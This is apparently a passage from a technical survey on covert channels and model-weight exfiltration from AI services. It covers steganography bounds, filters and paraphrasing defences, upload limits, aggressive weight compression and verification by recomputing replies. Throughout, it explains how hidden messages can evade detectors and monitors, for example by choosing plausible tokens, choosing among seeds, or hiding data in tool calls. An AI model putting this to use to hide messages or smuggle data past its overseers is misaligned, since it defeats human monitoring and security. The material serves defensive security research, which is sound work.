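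An AI or an intruder could use the same features deliberately. A model that can stop its reply after any number of tokens from 1 to 1,000 can send about 10 bits to an eavesdropper who sees the reply's length but can't read its text.

### Tool calls

An agent also sends information out whenever it uses a tool, and a search query can contain as much free text as a reply. *Silent Egress* (2026) shows that sensitive data can leave through an agent's tool calls without appearing in its visible output, which is what safety checks usually cover.

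Even legitimate tool calls reveal something about the user. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,000 invented users, each with 17 attributes such as a health condition or religion. Agents made 67,950 tool calls while carrying out tasks for these users in travel, health, shopping and career learning. Language models then tried to infer the attributes from the tool calls, without seeing the conversations. For instance, a request for travel at certain times and by certain means may hint at the user's religion or a disability.

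The models were right 26.25% of the time, compared with 17.97% when they guessed without seeing any tool calls. Their success rate rose to 32.77% when they could link one user's activity across all four areas, as a company that handles all of an agent's tool calls could. Most of the information came from what the agent asked and what the tools returned. Much less came from which tools it used and in what order. The models got only 35 of 16,000 specific identifying details right. These modest averages may not apply to real people, whose habits could be more or less revealing than those of invented users.

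### A gateway that erases hidden signals

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to close many of these routes at once. It is intended for an international agreement on AI under which an inspector must check that a data centre runs only the work its operator declares. Because the operator might try to smuggle out the results of undeclared work, all traffic between the data centre and the outside world would pass through the gateway.

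It computes a short digital fingerprint (a hash) of the data in each group of packets and sends the hash to the inspector. The inspector can later pick any hash and require the operator to produce the matching data. A separate facility then repeats the computation to check that it gives the same result.

The gateway also overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender could use for signalling. One such field can take about 28,000 values, so it can carry almost 15 bits per connection. Fixed values would remove the signal but make connections easier to hijack, so the gateway uses random ones. To generate these, the operator and the inspector each commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side controls the result.

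The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule to remove signals in their timing. Retransmitting the traffic also removes signals hidden in physical properties of the light in the cable. Passive optical splitters let each side watch what the other's equipment does without interfering, so the two sides never have to trust the same processor.

Re-timing packets alone leaves a large channel. On a fast link, the operator could choose how many packets to send in each hundredth of a second, from none to about 625,000. Each choice carries about 19 bits, so the channel carries about 1,900 bits per second, 19 times the 1985 threshold for a "high" channel. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose that the gateway fix both the order and the number of packets from each connection. The operator could then signal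 only by opening and closing connections.

The operator could also leak information by faking hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 200,000 AI chips would have about 96 real failures a day. If each fake failure cuts off a reply of up to 8,000 tokens, the choice of where to cut it carries up to 13 bits. At the normal failure rate, this gives about 1,250 bits a day, or 0.014 bits per second, well below the rate at which the 1985 guideline recommends keeping records. Stealing a terabyte this way would take about 18 million years, but a six-digit code could be sent with only two failures, and a 256-bit key in about five hours. The real capacity may be higher, because an accomplice who can watch many connections also gains information from which replies fail. Cankaya and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious failure rates and, if necessary, having the gateway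 add its own fake failures.

They think trying to stop every bit from leaking is probably futile. They worry more about an operator who runs a long secret computation and then signals a short result, which the gateway cannot prevent by itself. The design also doesn't limit hidden messages coming into the data centre, for example inside users' prompts. Nor does it limit signals that bypass the network cables, such as radio emissions or changes in power use or heat. Stopping those signals would require physical monitoring of the site. Nobody has yet tested the complete gateway.

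The largest channel that Cankaya and colleagues estimate is the text of the AI's replies. Even if an inspector checks the replies by repeating the computation, small differences between runs allow about 0.1 hidden bits per token. A data centre with 200,000 chips working at full capacity could send out 40 million hidden bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

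## Hidden messages in ordinary text

The largest leak that Cankaya and colleagues estimated was the text of the AI's replies. An intruder who wants to use that text without attracting attention needs steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking content so that observers don't notice there is one. Encryption alone would conceal only what the message says.

### The prisoners' problem

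Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, posed the standard version of the problem in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages but reads each one and passes on only those that look innocent. The prisoners expect the warden to forge messages too, so they insist that each message include a code proving who wrote it.

Simmons showed that the prisoners can use part of this code to carry a secret message. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* later summarized the result in bits. If each message carries r bits of authentication, the prisoners can use l of them for a secret message, as long as l is less than r, leaving r − l bits for authentication. With 20 bits of authentication, for example, a forger who guesses the code succeeds about once in a million tries. If the prisoners use 10 of those bits for their plans,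 the forger succeeds about once in a thousand tries. The visible message stays the same, and under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden one would be as hard for the warden as breaking the underlying cipher.

In an AI service, the operator is the warden, and the prisoners are an intruder on the server and an accomplice who receives the replies. The authentication code could hide a secret because it looked random to the warden. A chatbot's reply can also hide one, since the software picks each token partly at random.

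### What a detector can catch

In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed measuring how far message-bearing text departs from ordinary text. Let c(x) be the probability that an ordinary sender writes the text x, and s(x) the probability that a sender with a hidden message writes it. The relative entropy between the two is

D(C‖S) = Σ c(x) log₂ (c(x)/s(x))

A scheme is ε-secure if this relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero, which means that both senders write every text with the same probability. Suppose ordinary letters open with "Dear" half the time and "Hello" half the time, while the prisoners' letters open with "Dear" 60% of the time and "Hello" 40%. The relative entropy of the opening word is then ½ log₂ (0.5/0.6) + ½ log₂ (0.5/0.4), or about 0.03 bits.

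This number limits every possible detector, whether it is a human reader, a statistical test or another AI. A detector takes in a text and either flags it or lets it pass. That is a form of processing, and processing cannot increase relative entropy, just as it cannot increase mutual information. So if a detector flags a share a of ordinary texts and a share b of message-bearing ones,

a log₂ (a/b) + (1−a) log₂ ((1−a)/(1−b)) ≤ ε

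If ε = 0.01 bits, a detector that never raises a false alarm can catch at most 0.7% of the texts that carry hidden messages, and one that flags 1% of ordinary texts can catch at most 2.7%. The catch rate can never exceed the false alarm rate by more than 5.9 percentage points.

A warden who reads many texts detects hidden messages more reliably, because the relative entropies of independent texts add up. The table assumes that the warden judges a whole batch of texts at once and flags 1% of the batches that contain no hidden messages.

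| Texts in the batch | Total relative entropy | Most message-bearing batches it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 bits | 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.1 bits | 9.8% |
| 100 | 1 bit | 53% |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 99.9% |

These are upper limits, and a real detector may do much worse, but they show why a small ε protects only a sender with little to send. Someone smuggling out a large file needs ε to be zero or extremely close to it, because any visible difference would add up over millions of replies.

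### The entropy limit

A sender who wants to stay hidden can't put more bits into a text than the text's entropy. Rinberg and colleagues, in their work on stolen model weights, derive this from Shannon's source coding theorem. If texts with an entropy of 100 bits could reliably carry random 150-bit messages, anyone could shrink such a message to about 100 bits by hiding it in a text and compressing the text. No method can compress random messages that much, so no such hiding scheme can exist. A perfectly secure scheme produces texts with the same entropy as ordinary ones, so its limit is the entropy of ordinary text.

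In the earlier case, low average entropy did not protect the operator because nothing forced the AI to keep to it. A sender that needs to avoid detection does have to keep to it. But a sender that wants to get out one six-digit code can put it in a single odd-looking reply and accept that the operator may notice afterwards, so it is limited only by the 16.6 bits that each token can carry.

*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives perfectly secure schemes for sources in which each item depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. As the texts get longer, the number of hidden bits approaches its upper limit, the entropy of the source. The sender needs to know how many earlier items each one depends on, but not the source's probabilities.

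Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, removed the restriction on the source. They assume that everyone involved, including the detector, knows the exact probabilities of ordinary text. Their main theorem is that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it amounts to a coupling. A coupling here is a joint probability distribution over encrypted messages and texts in which each keeps its usual probabilities when viewed separately. The perfectly secure schemes that carry the most information are the couplings with the lowest joint entropy.

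They tested an approximate version of such a scheme on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and on models that generate speech and images. The relative entropy they measured was about as small as the computer's rounding error. Three earlier methods had relative entropies many orders of magnitude larger and generally hid fewer bits.

*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that the method gets some of the hidden bits wrong and needs too much computation to be practical with a full vocabulary. Newer schemes have largely solved the computation problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes one that preserves the model's probabilities, uses nearly all the available entropy and does not slow the model's writing. Another works through an ordinary paid connection to a model, so the sender never needs to see the probabilities.

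### Detectors with limited computing power

Perfect security holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. Real detectors have limited power, which a sender can exploit. In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn considered a sender who can sample ordinary text but doesn't know its probabilities. The detector can also sample ordinary text freely and can choose the messages that the sender hides. It lacks only the secret key that the sender and receiver share.

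They proved that this sender can still escape detection if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and much of cryptography already depends on them. The ordinary text must also leave the sender some choice. In their model, every possible next block of text must have a probability below one half.

*Provably Secure Steganography*, a longer 2009 paper by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, gives a scheme that carries nearly as many bits as any scheme can under these conditions. It also argues that one-way functions are necessary as well as sufficient for secure steganography. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016) dispute that they are necessary, and describe a scheme that works on any communication channel, is about as efficient, and is secure without assuming that one-way functions exist. A defender therefore can't count on a breakthrough in code-breaking to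 expose hidden messages.

The proofs in the 2002 paper assume that the sender can return to the same point in a conversation and draw a fresh continuation each time. Hopper and colleagues cautioned that a person may be unable to do this, and that a real warden would exploit the failure. A language model can do it as often as required. An intruder who controls the server doesn't even need samples, because the model computes the exact probability of every token, which is what the perfect schemes require.

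### Why filtering the text is not enough

During the Second World War, postal censors crossed out long strings of digits and anything else that looked sensitive. Rinberg and colleagues discuss two modern equivalents. One searches replies for suspicious patterns, such as long runs of numbers. The other uses a reference model to measure how surprising each reply is and flags the most surprising ones. Both can stop an intruder who pastes stolen data directly into a reply. But an intruder can evade the pattern search by turning the numbers into words, and the surprise test by choosing only among tokens that the model could plausibly have picked.

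Adding more filters of this kind doesn't solve the problem. If message-bearing replies have the same probabilities as ordinary ones, every filter that sees only the text flags both at the same rate. Rinberg and colleagues restate a result from the 2002 paper in terms of filters, saying that for any filter that runs in reasonable time, there is a hiding scheme that it catches barely more often than it raises false alarms. The hidden messages can be nearly as long as the text's min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the most likely text.

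A filter can limit hidden messages to fewer bits than the entropy of ordinary text only by rejecting some ordinary replies too. For example, if an operator allows only a model's 1,000 most likely answers, an intruder can hide at most about 10 bits in each reply, but honest users can't get any other answers either.

Making the model's output more predictable, for example by lowering the temperature, also limits how much information can be hidden in it. Giving the checker more than the text helps too. A checker that can't see the user's question has to accept a good answer to any question, so an intruder can also hide information in the choice of which question to answer. A checker that has the question, the model and the random seed behind each draw can recompute the reply. Rinberg and colleagues found that only about 2% of tokens then remain undetermined.

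### How much one reply can hold

If ordinary replies have an entropy of 2 bits per token, a 500-token reply can hide at most 1,000 bits, which is enough for three 256-bit encryption keys. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take about eight billion such replies.

Two bits per token is high for a chatbot. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the entropy of several open models and reported it as a branching factor, the effective number of options for each token. A branching factor of 4 means the next token is as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options, which is 2 bits. In general, the entropy in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the branching factor.

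The table converts some of their results. The stories come from one family of models at successive stages of training, and the exam answers are to science and mathematics questions.

| Text | Branching factor | Bits per token | Most hidden bits in 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, before chat training | 4.05 | 2.02 | 1,009 |
| Stories, after training on example replies | 2.35 | 1.23 | 616 |
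| Stories, after further training on preferences | 2.17 | 1.12 | 559 |
| Exam answers, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 0.36 | 178 |
| Exam answers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1.23 | 0.30 | 149 |

By these figures, a 500-token story from a fully trained model could hide two encryption keys, but an exam answer of that length couldn't hide one. Stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 14 billion stories or, with the last model in the table, 54 billion exam answers. A six-digit code would fit into 18 tokens of a story or 67 tokens of an exam answer. Predictable text makes stealing weights several times slower, but it offers almost no protection for a short secret.

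The reduction is a side effect of training models to be helpful. In the tasks Yang and colleagues tested, this training typically divided the branching factor by two to five, removing 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of a reply, it could drop from 12 to 1.2. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) also reports that modern models write more fluently but leave less room for hidden data because their predictions have lower entropy.

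The table may be optimistic for the defender. Yang and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds because a limited number of samples misses rare, unpredictable passages. Their settings also excluded the least likely tokens, which together make up roughly a tenth of the probability at each step. They measured the exam answers at a temperature of 0.6, and a higher temperature would leave more entropy. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones may differ.

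Entropy also depends on the request, which an outside accomplice can choose. The table shows a large gap between stories and exam answers. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell as the model continued writing. Surprising news in the middle of an agent's task had a similar effect, though it was weaker in models with heavier training. An operator who measures the average entropy of normal traffic will therefore underestimate how much an intruder can hide in replies to well-chosen prompts.

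A language model may also be able to hide messages in its own writing without outside software, and the same entropy limit applies.

### Rewording the replies

The operator could have a second, trusted model rewrite every reply before it is sent. Censors did this by hand in the last century. One changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied suspiciously, "is father dead or deceased?" If the sender and recipient had agreed to encode a bit in the choice between those two words, the censor's change destroyed it.

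To see how much rewording removes, split the entropy of a reply into two parts:

H(text) = H(meaning) + H(wording | meaning)

The last term is the uncertainty about the wording that remains once the meaning is fixed. If the second model works only from the meaning of the original and chooses its own words, the rewritten reply depends on the original only through that meaning. By the data-processing inequality, it then can't carry more than H(meaning) hidden bits from the original. This holds only if the intruder doesn't also control the second model, since they could use it to insert another message.

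The choice of what to say can still carry a lot of hidden information. Suppose a user asks for five good novels, and the chatbot normally picks five at random from a list of 20 that it considers equally good. There are 15,504 possible selections, so the choice of books can carry 13.9 bits. If the order is also random, it can carry another log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits. The total of 20.8 bits is enough for a six-digit code, which would survive changes to every word around the titles. The operator can remove the 6.9 bits by sorting the titles alphabetically. Removing the other 13.9 would mean recommending different books or always recommending the same ones.

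It is harder to say how much of the entropy of real replies comes from wording and how much from meaning. Yang and colleagues point out that the branching factor counts two phrasings of the same idea as different outputs, so their figures can't separate wording from meaning. Other researchers estimate the entropy of meaning by sampling many answers to a question and grouping those that mean the same thing. The split presumably varies with the task. Most of the choice in a one-line factual answer is in the phrasing, while a story has a plot, characters and setting that a faithful rewrite would have to keep.

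Some replies can barely be reworded. A rewriter can't paraphrase a quotation or a table of figures. In a computer program, it can rename variables and rearrange some lines, but it must preserve what the program does.

Hopper and colleagues studied wardens who alter messages, such as the wartime censors who deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case they contained a code. They found that a hidden message's survival depends on how much information about the original text remains after the worst alteration the warden is allowed to make. No hidden message gets through if the warden can replace each letter with an unrelated one. But if the warden has to leave ordinary correspondence usable, prisoners can design their messages to survive the changes. Hopper and colleagues give a scheme for this that works at close to the highest possible rate. An operator who rewrites an AI's replies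 is under the same constraint, because the rewritten replies must keep the meaning that customers are paying for.

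## Limiting the theft of model weights

Counting bits works better for model weights than for any shorter secret. A few dozen tokens of ordinary text can hide a six-digit code, but a thief needs billions of replies to smuggle out a one-terabyte model. The operator knows the file's size and can measure how much data leaves its servers. A fragment of the file is also worth far less than the whole, since a thief with nine-tenths of it still lacks 800 billion bits and has no chance of guessing them.

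### Upload limits

An upload limit, or egress limit, is a hard cap on how much data may leave a data centre in a given time. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt worked out how such a cap could protect AI models. Most files worth stealing, such as emails and source code, are small enough to be hidden in normal traffic. Weights are so large that an operator might find a cap that leaves room for the model's replies to every customer but delays a thief who controls every computer inside the data centre.

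Greenblatt hoped that a model's total output over its lifetime might take up less space than its weights. Suppose a future model's weights fill 100 TB, and it writes a 100,000-token book for each of the world's 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in total. If the operator could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, the books would fit into 10 TB, and a thief who replaced them all with stolen data would get only a tenth of the weights. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply prevent any theft short of a physical break-in, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful defence even without such a strong guarantee.

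Today's models write much more text relative to their size. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post about experiments with compressed replies, assumes that a leading company's models produce about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model's weights also take up about 1 TB. An upload limit just high enough for this text would then delay a thief by one day. Even if the text were compressed to 0.1 bits per token, it would take up as much space as the weights after about 160 days. With these numbers, an upload limit can only delay a theft.

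Both figures are rough. The post reaches 1 TB of text a day by scaling up traffic at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. It counts a trillion tokens at two bytes each as 500 GB, but the correct total is 2 TB, so its assumptions lead to about 4 TB a day. A commenter used figures from OpenAI, Google and xAI to estimate that a data centre emits 1 to 10 TB a day and that the weights also take up 1 to 10 TB. The post's author largely agreed. Those ranges imply a delay of between about two hours and ten days.

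Slowing a theft of model weights from minutes to weeks gives people time to find the intruder and disconnect the servers. If the theft takes years, newer models will have made the stolen one obsolete. According to *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Anthropic has made egress limits part of its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it activated in May 2025. Another advantage of these limits, according to the post, is that they are simple. Enforcing one should take fewer than 200 lines of code, or just a cable that can't carry more data than the limit allows.

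The cap applies only to the routes that are measured. Redwood Research describes a building with thick walls, a single entrance and a metal shield against radio signals. Guards would search everyone who leaves. Optical splitters on the outgoing cable would feed several independent counters, so that an intruder could not hide traffic by taking over one of them. An attacker could still drill through a wall or smuggle out a storage device, but either would be much harder than breaking in over the internet.

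### Compressing the replies

The operator can set a tighter limit without cutting off any users by compressing replies before they leave. Redwood Research proposed an inner data centre that holds the valuable model and an outer one that deals with users. Both also hold a weaker model whose theft the operator could tolerate. The outer centre passes each question inwards with an identification number. The valuable model writes a reply, and the inner centre compresses it by arithmetic coding, using the weaker model's predictions. The outer centre decompresses the reply with its own copy of the weaker model and sends it to the user.

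Much of what a model reads and writes doesn't have to leave the inner data centre. The question doesn't need to be sent back, because the outer centre already has it, and the model's private reasoning and rejected drafts can stay inside. The company's own researchers, who may use the model heavily, could work in a third data centre next door with its own upload limit.

Redwood's Fabien Roger tested the idea on replies from small open models that always chose their most likely token. A weaker model trained to imitate them could compress these replies to less than 1 bit per token. Reaching 0.1 bits per token seemed unlikely without further measures, such as training the stronger model to write text that the weaker one can predict.

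Rinberg and colleagues measured their ratios of 0.18 and 0.09 on real conversations, relative to the most that a token can carry in their compressing model's vocabulary, about 15 bits. The 1 TB estimate is based on two bytes per token, which is close to that maximum, so the ratios would reduce 1 TB a day to 180 or 90 GB. The minimum time for a theft would then rise from one day to 5.6 or 11 days, which the post rounds to 5 and 10.

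The ratio of 0.09 requires the operator to compress each reply with a module trained on the right topic. When a program chose the module from the user's question alone, it picked the right topic just 55% of the time, but the ratio rose only to 0.10. Modules for the wrong topic compressed replies slightly worse, because all ten were trained on the same kind of chatbot conversation. On a second collection of conversations, compressing with the right modules also gave a ratio of 0.10.

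A real limit has to be looser than these averages suggest. Even with the right module, the ratio ranged from 0.05 for role-play to 0.11 for general chat, so a shift in what people talk about could double the traffic. Demand also varies during the day. The operator can allow short bursts while capping the daily total, but a thief can use any spare capacity under the cap, so allowing twice the usual traffic halves the time by which the limit delays a theft.

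Arithmetic coding is also fragile because both ends must calculate exactly the same probabilities, and different machines round numbers slightly differently. A tiny mismatch can make the outer centre decode a wrong token, which changes the weak model's next prediction and ruins the rest of the reply. Rinberg and colleagues limited the damage by restarting the code at regular intervals, but they describe reliable compression across different machines as an open problem.

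An operator who doesn't need to preserve the exact words can compress outputs further. When Rinberg and colleagues asked Anthropic's Opus to rewrite its competition mathematics solutions as briefly as possible, the ratio fell from 0.073 to 0.039. The rewritten solutions were harder to compress per character because they lacked predictable phrases such as "Step 1", but they were only about a quarter as long. The post estimates that rewriting mathematics and programming answers would extend the delay from 10 days to 20. The ten-question exchange described earlier would extend it to 250 days if it always worked.

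### Compressing the weights

The thief can use compression too. Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, which limits how far they can compress them. A thief can go further by accepting a copy that needs a lot of repair before it runs. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how small such a copy can be.

They divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with a reference to the closest match in a shared list. They then did the same with the remaining errors, up to four times. To restore the model, they rebuilt approximate weights from the references and trained the result further on ordinary text.

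With Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, this reduced each weight from 16 bits to 1.15. The restored model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was only 1.6% lower. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The repair used a billion tokens of training text, roughly 0.01% of the original training text. A model with random weights did no better than chance after the same training, so the restored model's abilities must have come from the compressed file.

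The evidence for 100-fold compression is less direct. Larger models seem easier to compress, and Llama-3-70B's weights kept most of their accuracy at 0.1 bits each, which would be 160-fold. But that accuracy is how close the rebuilt weights are to the originals, not whether a model restored from them could still answer questions well.

These ratios also start from 16 bits per weight, but companies often run models at 8 or 4. If a one-terabyte file already stores each weight in 8 bits, compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight shrinks the file about sevenfold, to 144 GB, which would take 1.6 days to steal at 90 GB a day. A full 16-fold reduction would shorten that to 17 hours.

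The first tenth of a model's file is nearly worthless, but a thief who can take only a tenth of the bits can instead take a compressed, lower-quality copy of the whole model. Brown and colleagues found that quality declines smoothly as the copy shrinks, down to roughly 0.1 bits per weight in the small models they tested. The operator should therefore compare the upload limit with the size of the smallest copy worth stealing, which could be 10 to 150 GB for a one-terabyte model.

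A smaller file also gives the operator less time to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief hides data in replies to fake accounts and that the operator has a fixed chance p of detecting this each day. The time needed in days and the chance of success are then

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

P(success) = (1 − p)^T

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of those bits that can hold stolen data. Suppose a theft would take 100 days without compression and the operator has a 1% chance of noticing it each day. The thief then has a 37% chance of success. With 16-fold compression, the theft takes just over six days and the chance rises to 94%.

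Fake accounts that request only as much text as ordinary users would be too slow to steal a model's weights. Brown and colleagues put typical use at about 5,000 words a day, or perhaps 6,700 tokens. If each token carries one hidden bit, 10,000 such accounts would need over 300 years to collect a terabyte of weights, and more than three years even with 100-fold compression. A thief would need accounts that request far more text, or a service that also outputs images, voice or video.

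Greenblatt suggested making stolen pieces of a model's weights harder to fit together. The operator can regularly shuffle the order of the model's internal units without changing what the model does. A thief who copies the weights over several weeks would then have pieces from differently ordered versions and need extra effort or bandwidth to match them. Brown and colleagues tested such defences and ways to make weights harder to compress. They preferred a hidden watermark in the weights, which needs few resources and is reasonably hard to remove. It can help trace a stolen model but doesn't prevent the theft.

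### Checking replies by running the model again

An upload limit counts every outgoing bit as potentially stolen. But the model produced most of the bits in a reply to answer the user's question, and the operator can check this. *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes logging every question, every reply and the random seed behind each reply. A separate, trusted server then repeats the calculations for a random sample of the log.

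The server can't treat every difference between the two replies as suspicious, because computers don't always give identical results. They round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and on how many other requests it is handling. When Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the replies split into two or more continuations at about 5% of the points in the text. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, this happened at only 0.2% of the points.

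If the server regenerated a reply, a single benign difference from the logged one would make the rest differ too. The server therefore reads the logged reply and calculates, at each position, which tokens the model could have chosen next given the text before it. This takes several times less compute than writing a new reply because the server can process all the positions at once.

The server then scores each token by its fixed-seed sampling likelihood, the probability that an honest machine with that seed would have chosen the token, allowing for rounding errors. Suppose the sampling method lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, and the seed gives the number 0.500. The server calculates that token A covers 0.300 to 0.499, token B 0.499 to 0.700, and token C 0.700 to 0.950. It centres a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001 on 0.500 and measures how much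 of the curve falls within each segment. B gets 84%, A gets 16% and C gets practically nothing. An honest machine might have chosen A or B, but if the log contains C, something is wrong.

The operator sets a threshold τ and flags tokens that score below it. If A_t is the set of tokens that would pass at position t, a thief who avoids being flagged can send at most

Σ log₂ |A_t| bits

The sum is over all positions in the reply. The thief can send one bit at a position where two tokens can pass, as in the example, and no information where only one can. The remaining information is unexplained, meaning that the question, the model and the seed don't determine it.

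### The security game

Rinberg and colleagues state their guarantee as a game. An intruder on the server and an accomplice outside first agree on a strategy. The game then draws a random seed and a random string of n bits, which stands for the weights. The intruder sees both and writes a reply. A warden sees the seed and the reply, and if the warden flags the reply, the intruder and accomplice lose. Otherwise the accomplice reads the reply and tries to reproduce the whole string, and they win only if every bit is right.

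Without a reply, the accomplice could guess the string with probability 2^(−n). A warden is (α, ε)-exfiltration secure if it flags at most a share α of honest replies and no strategy can raise the chance of winning by more than ε. Theorem 5.1 covers a warden that flags any reply of ℓ tokens whose probability, given the seed, is less than 2^(−ℓτ). In this version τ is a number of bits per token, and

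ε ≤ (2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2^n

The proof uses the fact that the probabilities of all honest replies add up to 1, so at most 2^(ℓτ) of them can have a probability of 2^(−ℓτ) or more. An intruder who wants to avoid the warden has to choose one of these replies. By the Miracle theorem, a choice among 2^(ℓτ) messages can multiply the chance of guessing the string by at most 2^(ℓτ). If τ is 0.1 and the reply has 500 tokens, the intruder can send at most 50 bits.

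The theorem also limits the rate of false alarms, but this limit has no practical use. It is α = V^ℓ × 2^(−ℓτ), where V is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, α is below 1 only if τ is above 16.6 bits. At that level the theorem no longer restricts the leak, because 2^(ℓτ) exceeds the number of possible replies. The operator therefore has to measure the rate of false alarms by experiment.

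The limit is tighter if the accomplice doesn't know the seed and the intruder has too little time to search for convenient replies. For an approximation, Rinberg and colleagues assume that 2% of tokens have two acceptable values and the rest have one. Under one of their theorems, the leak is then at most slightly over 0.02 bits per token, or about 10 bits in a 500-token reply. They present another theorem as stronger, but its formula gives 0.86 bits per token with the same numbers. An intruder who picks unusual questions might also get replies in which more than 2% of tokens have more than one acceptable value.

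### Results for a 30-billion-parameter model

Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on honest replies to 500 real user prompts, each up to 500 tokens long. For Qwen3-30B, the largest of their four models, the check limited the information a thief could send undetected to less than 0.5% of what the text could carry, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days.

The paper gives the rate of false alarms as 10⁻², or 1%, in the abstract, but as 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%, in the list of contributions. The second is almost certainly right, because the graphs of the results show the rate in per cent. Since the rate is per token, about 5% of honest 500-token replies would contain at least one false alarm at 0.01%, compared with over 99% at 1%. The estimate also rests on few cases, since 0.01% of the roughly 250,000 tokens in the test is only 25.

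About 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score, so Rinberg and colleagues added a second test. If a token fails the first test but is among the model's eight most likely, they classify it as suspicious rather than dangerous and count it as at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. They considered only settings under which fewer than 0.5% of honest tokens were suspicious. The operator has to watch for replies that contain too many suspicious tokens. A thief who stays within the usual rate can also send information by choosing which tokens to make suspicious. At a rate of 0.5%, that choice can carry up to 0.045 bits per token. This amount is not included in their formula.

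The overall 0.5% limit is about 0.08 bits per token, and the uncounted part could raise that figure by about half. The 200-fold slowdown also assumes that the thief would otherwise use all 16.6 bits of every token, which would turn the replies into gibberish. A careful thief already has to keep the text natural and stay within its entropy. Chatbot conversations compress to roughly 1.5 to 3 bits per token, so checking replies would slow this thief about 18 to 36 times. For the exam answers with 0.3 bits per token, the slowdown would be less than fourfold.

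At 0.08 bits per token, a 500-token reply can hide 40 bits, enough for two six-digit codes. Stealing a terabyte of weights at that rate would take 200 billion replies.

### What the operator has to trust

The check reduces what has to be trusted from the many fast servers that run the model to a smaller set of slower, simpler ones. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the verification server runs its code correctly and doesn't leak anything. The log must contain exactly what went out, and no reply may leave without a matching question. The thief must also be unable to predict or influence which replies the server checks. The guarantee doesn't cover signals in timing or other side channels.

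The most delicate assumption concerns who controls the seed. In the main text, outside attackers may choose seeds, but in an appendix, no attacker may choose or influence them. The appendix's rule is safer. An intruder who can try 1,000 seeds and keep the most suitable reply can use it to send about 10 bits. That reply passes every check because the model would have produced it with that seed. A trusted machine should therefore generate the seeds, and the operator should limit how often the server can restart a reply.

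The operator doesn't need to check many replies to catch a large theft. If 1% of replies contain stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. A thief who fills whole replies with stolen data sends about 8,300 bits in each. If the server checks one reply in a million, it will, on average, check one of the thief's replies after about a gigabyte has left, which is a thousandth of the model. At that rate, a thief who needs only one reply to send a six-digit code has a 99.9999% chance of escaping the check.

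### A cap on all data and a cap on undetected data

An upload limit caps what a thief can send even if nobody is monitoring the output, while recomputation limits only what a thief can send without being noticed. The table shows the minimum time needed to steal a 1 TB model from a service that writes 1 TB of text a day.

| Data the thief can send | Full weights | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
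|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, uncompressed replies (1 TB a day) | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 14 minutes |
| All traffic, ratio 0.18 (180 GB a day) | 5.6 days | 8 hours | 1.3 hours |
| All traffic, ratio 0.09 (90 GB a day) | 11 days | 17 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Undetected data only (5 GB a day) | 200 days | 12.5 days | 2 days |

A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* objected to the first kind of figure because someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. The author agreed that a thief would probably use only part of the traffic. If the thief can use only a tenth of it, the times in the first three rows become ten times longer.

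The two measures work best together. Suppose the operator detects an open theft at once but takes an hour to disconnect the servers. With a limit of 1 TB a day, the thief can take 42 GB in that hour, which is more than enough for a copy of the weights compressed 100-fold. With a limit of 90 GB a day, the thief gets less than 4 GB. The tighter limit gives people time to act on the alarm, and the alarm discourages the thief from using the full limit.

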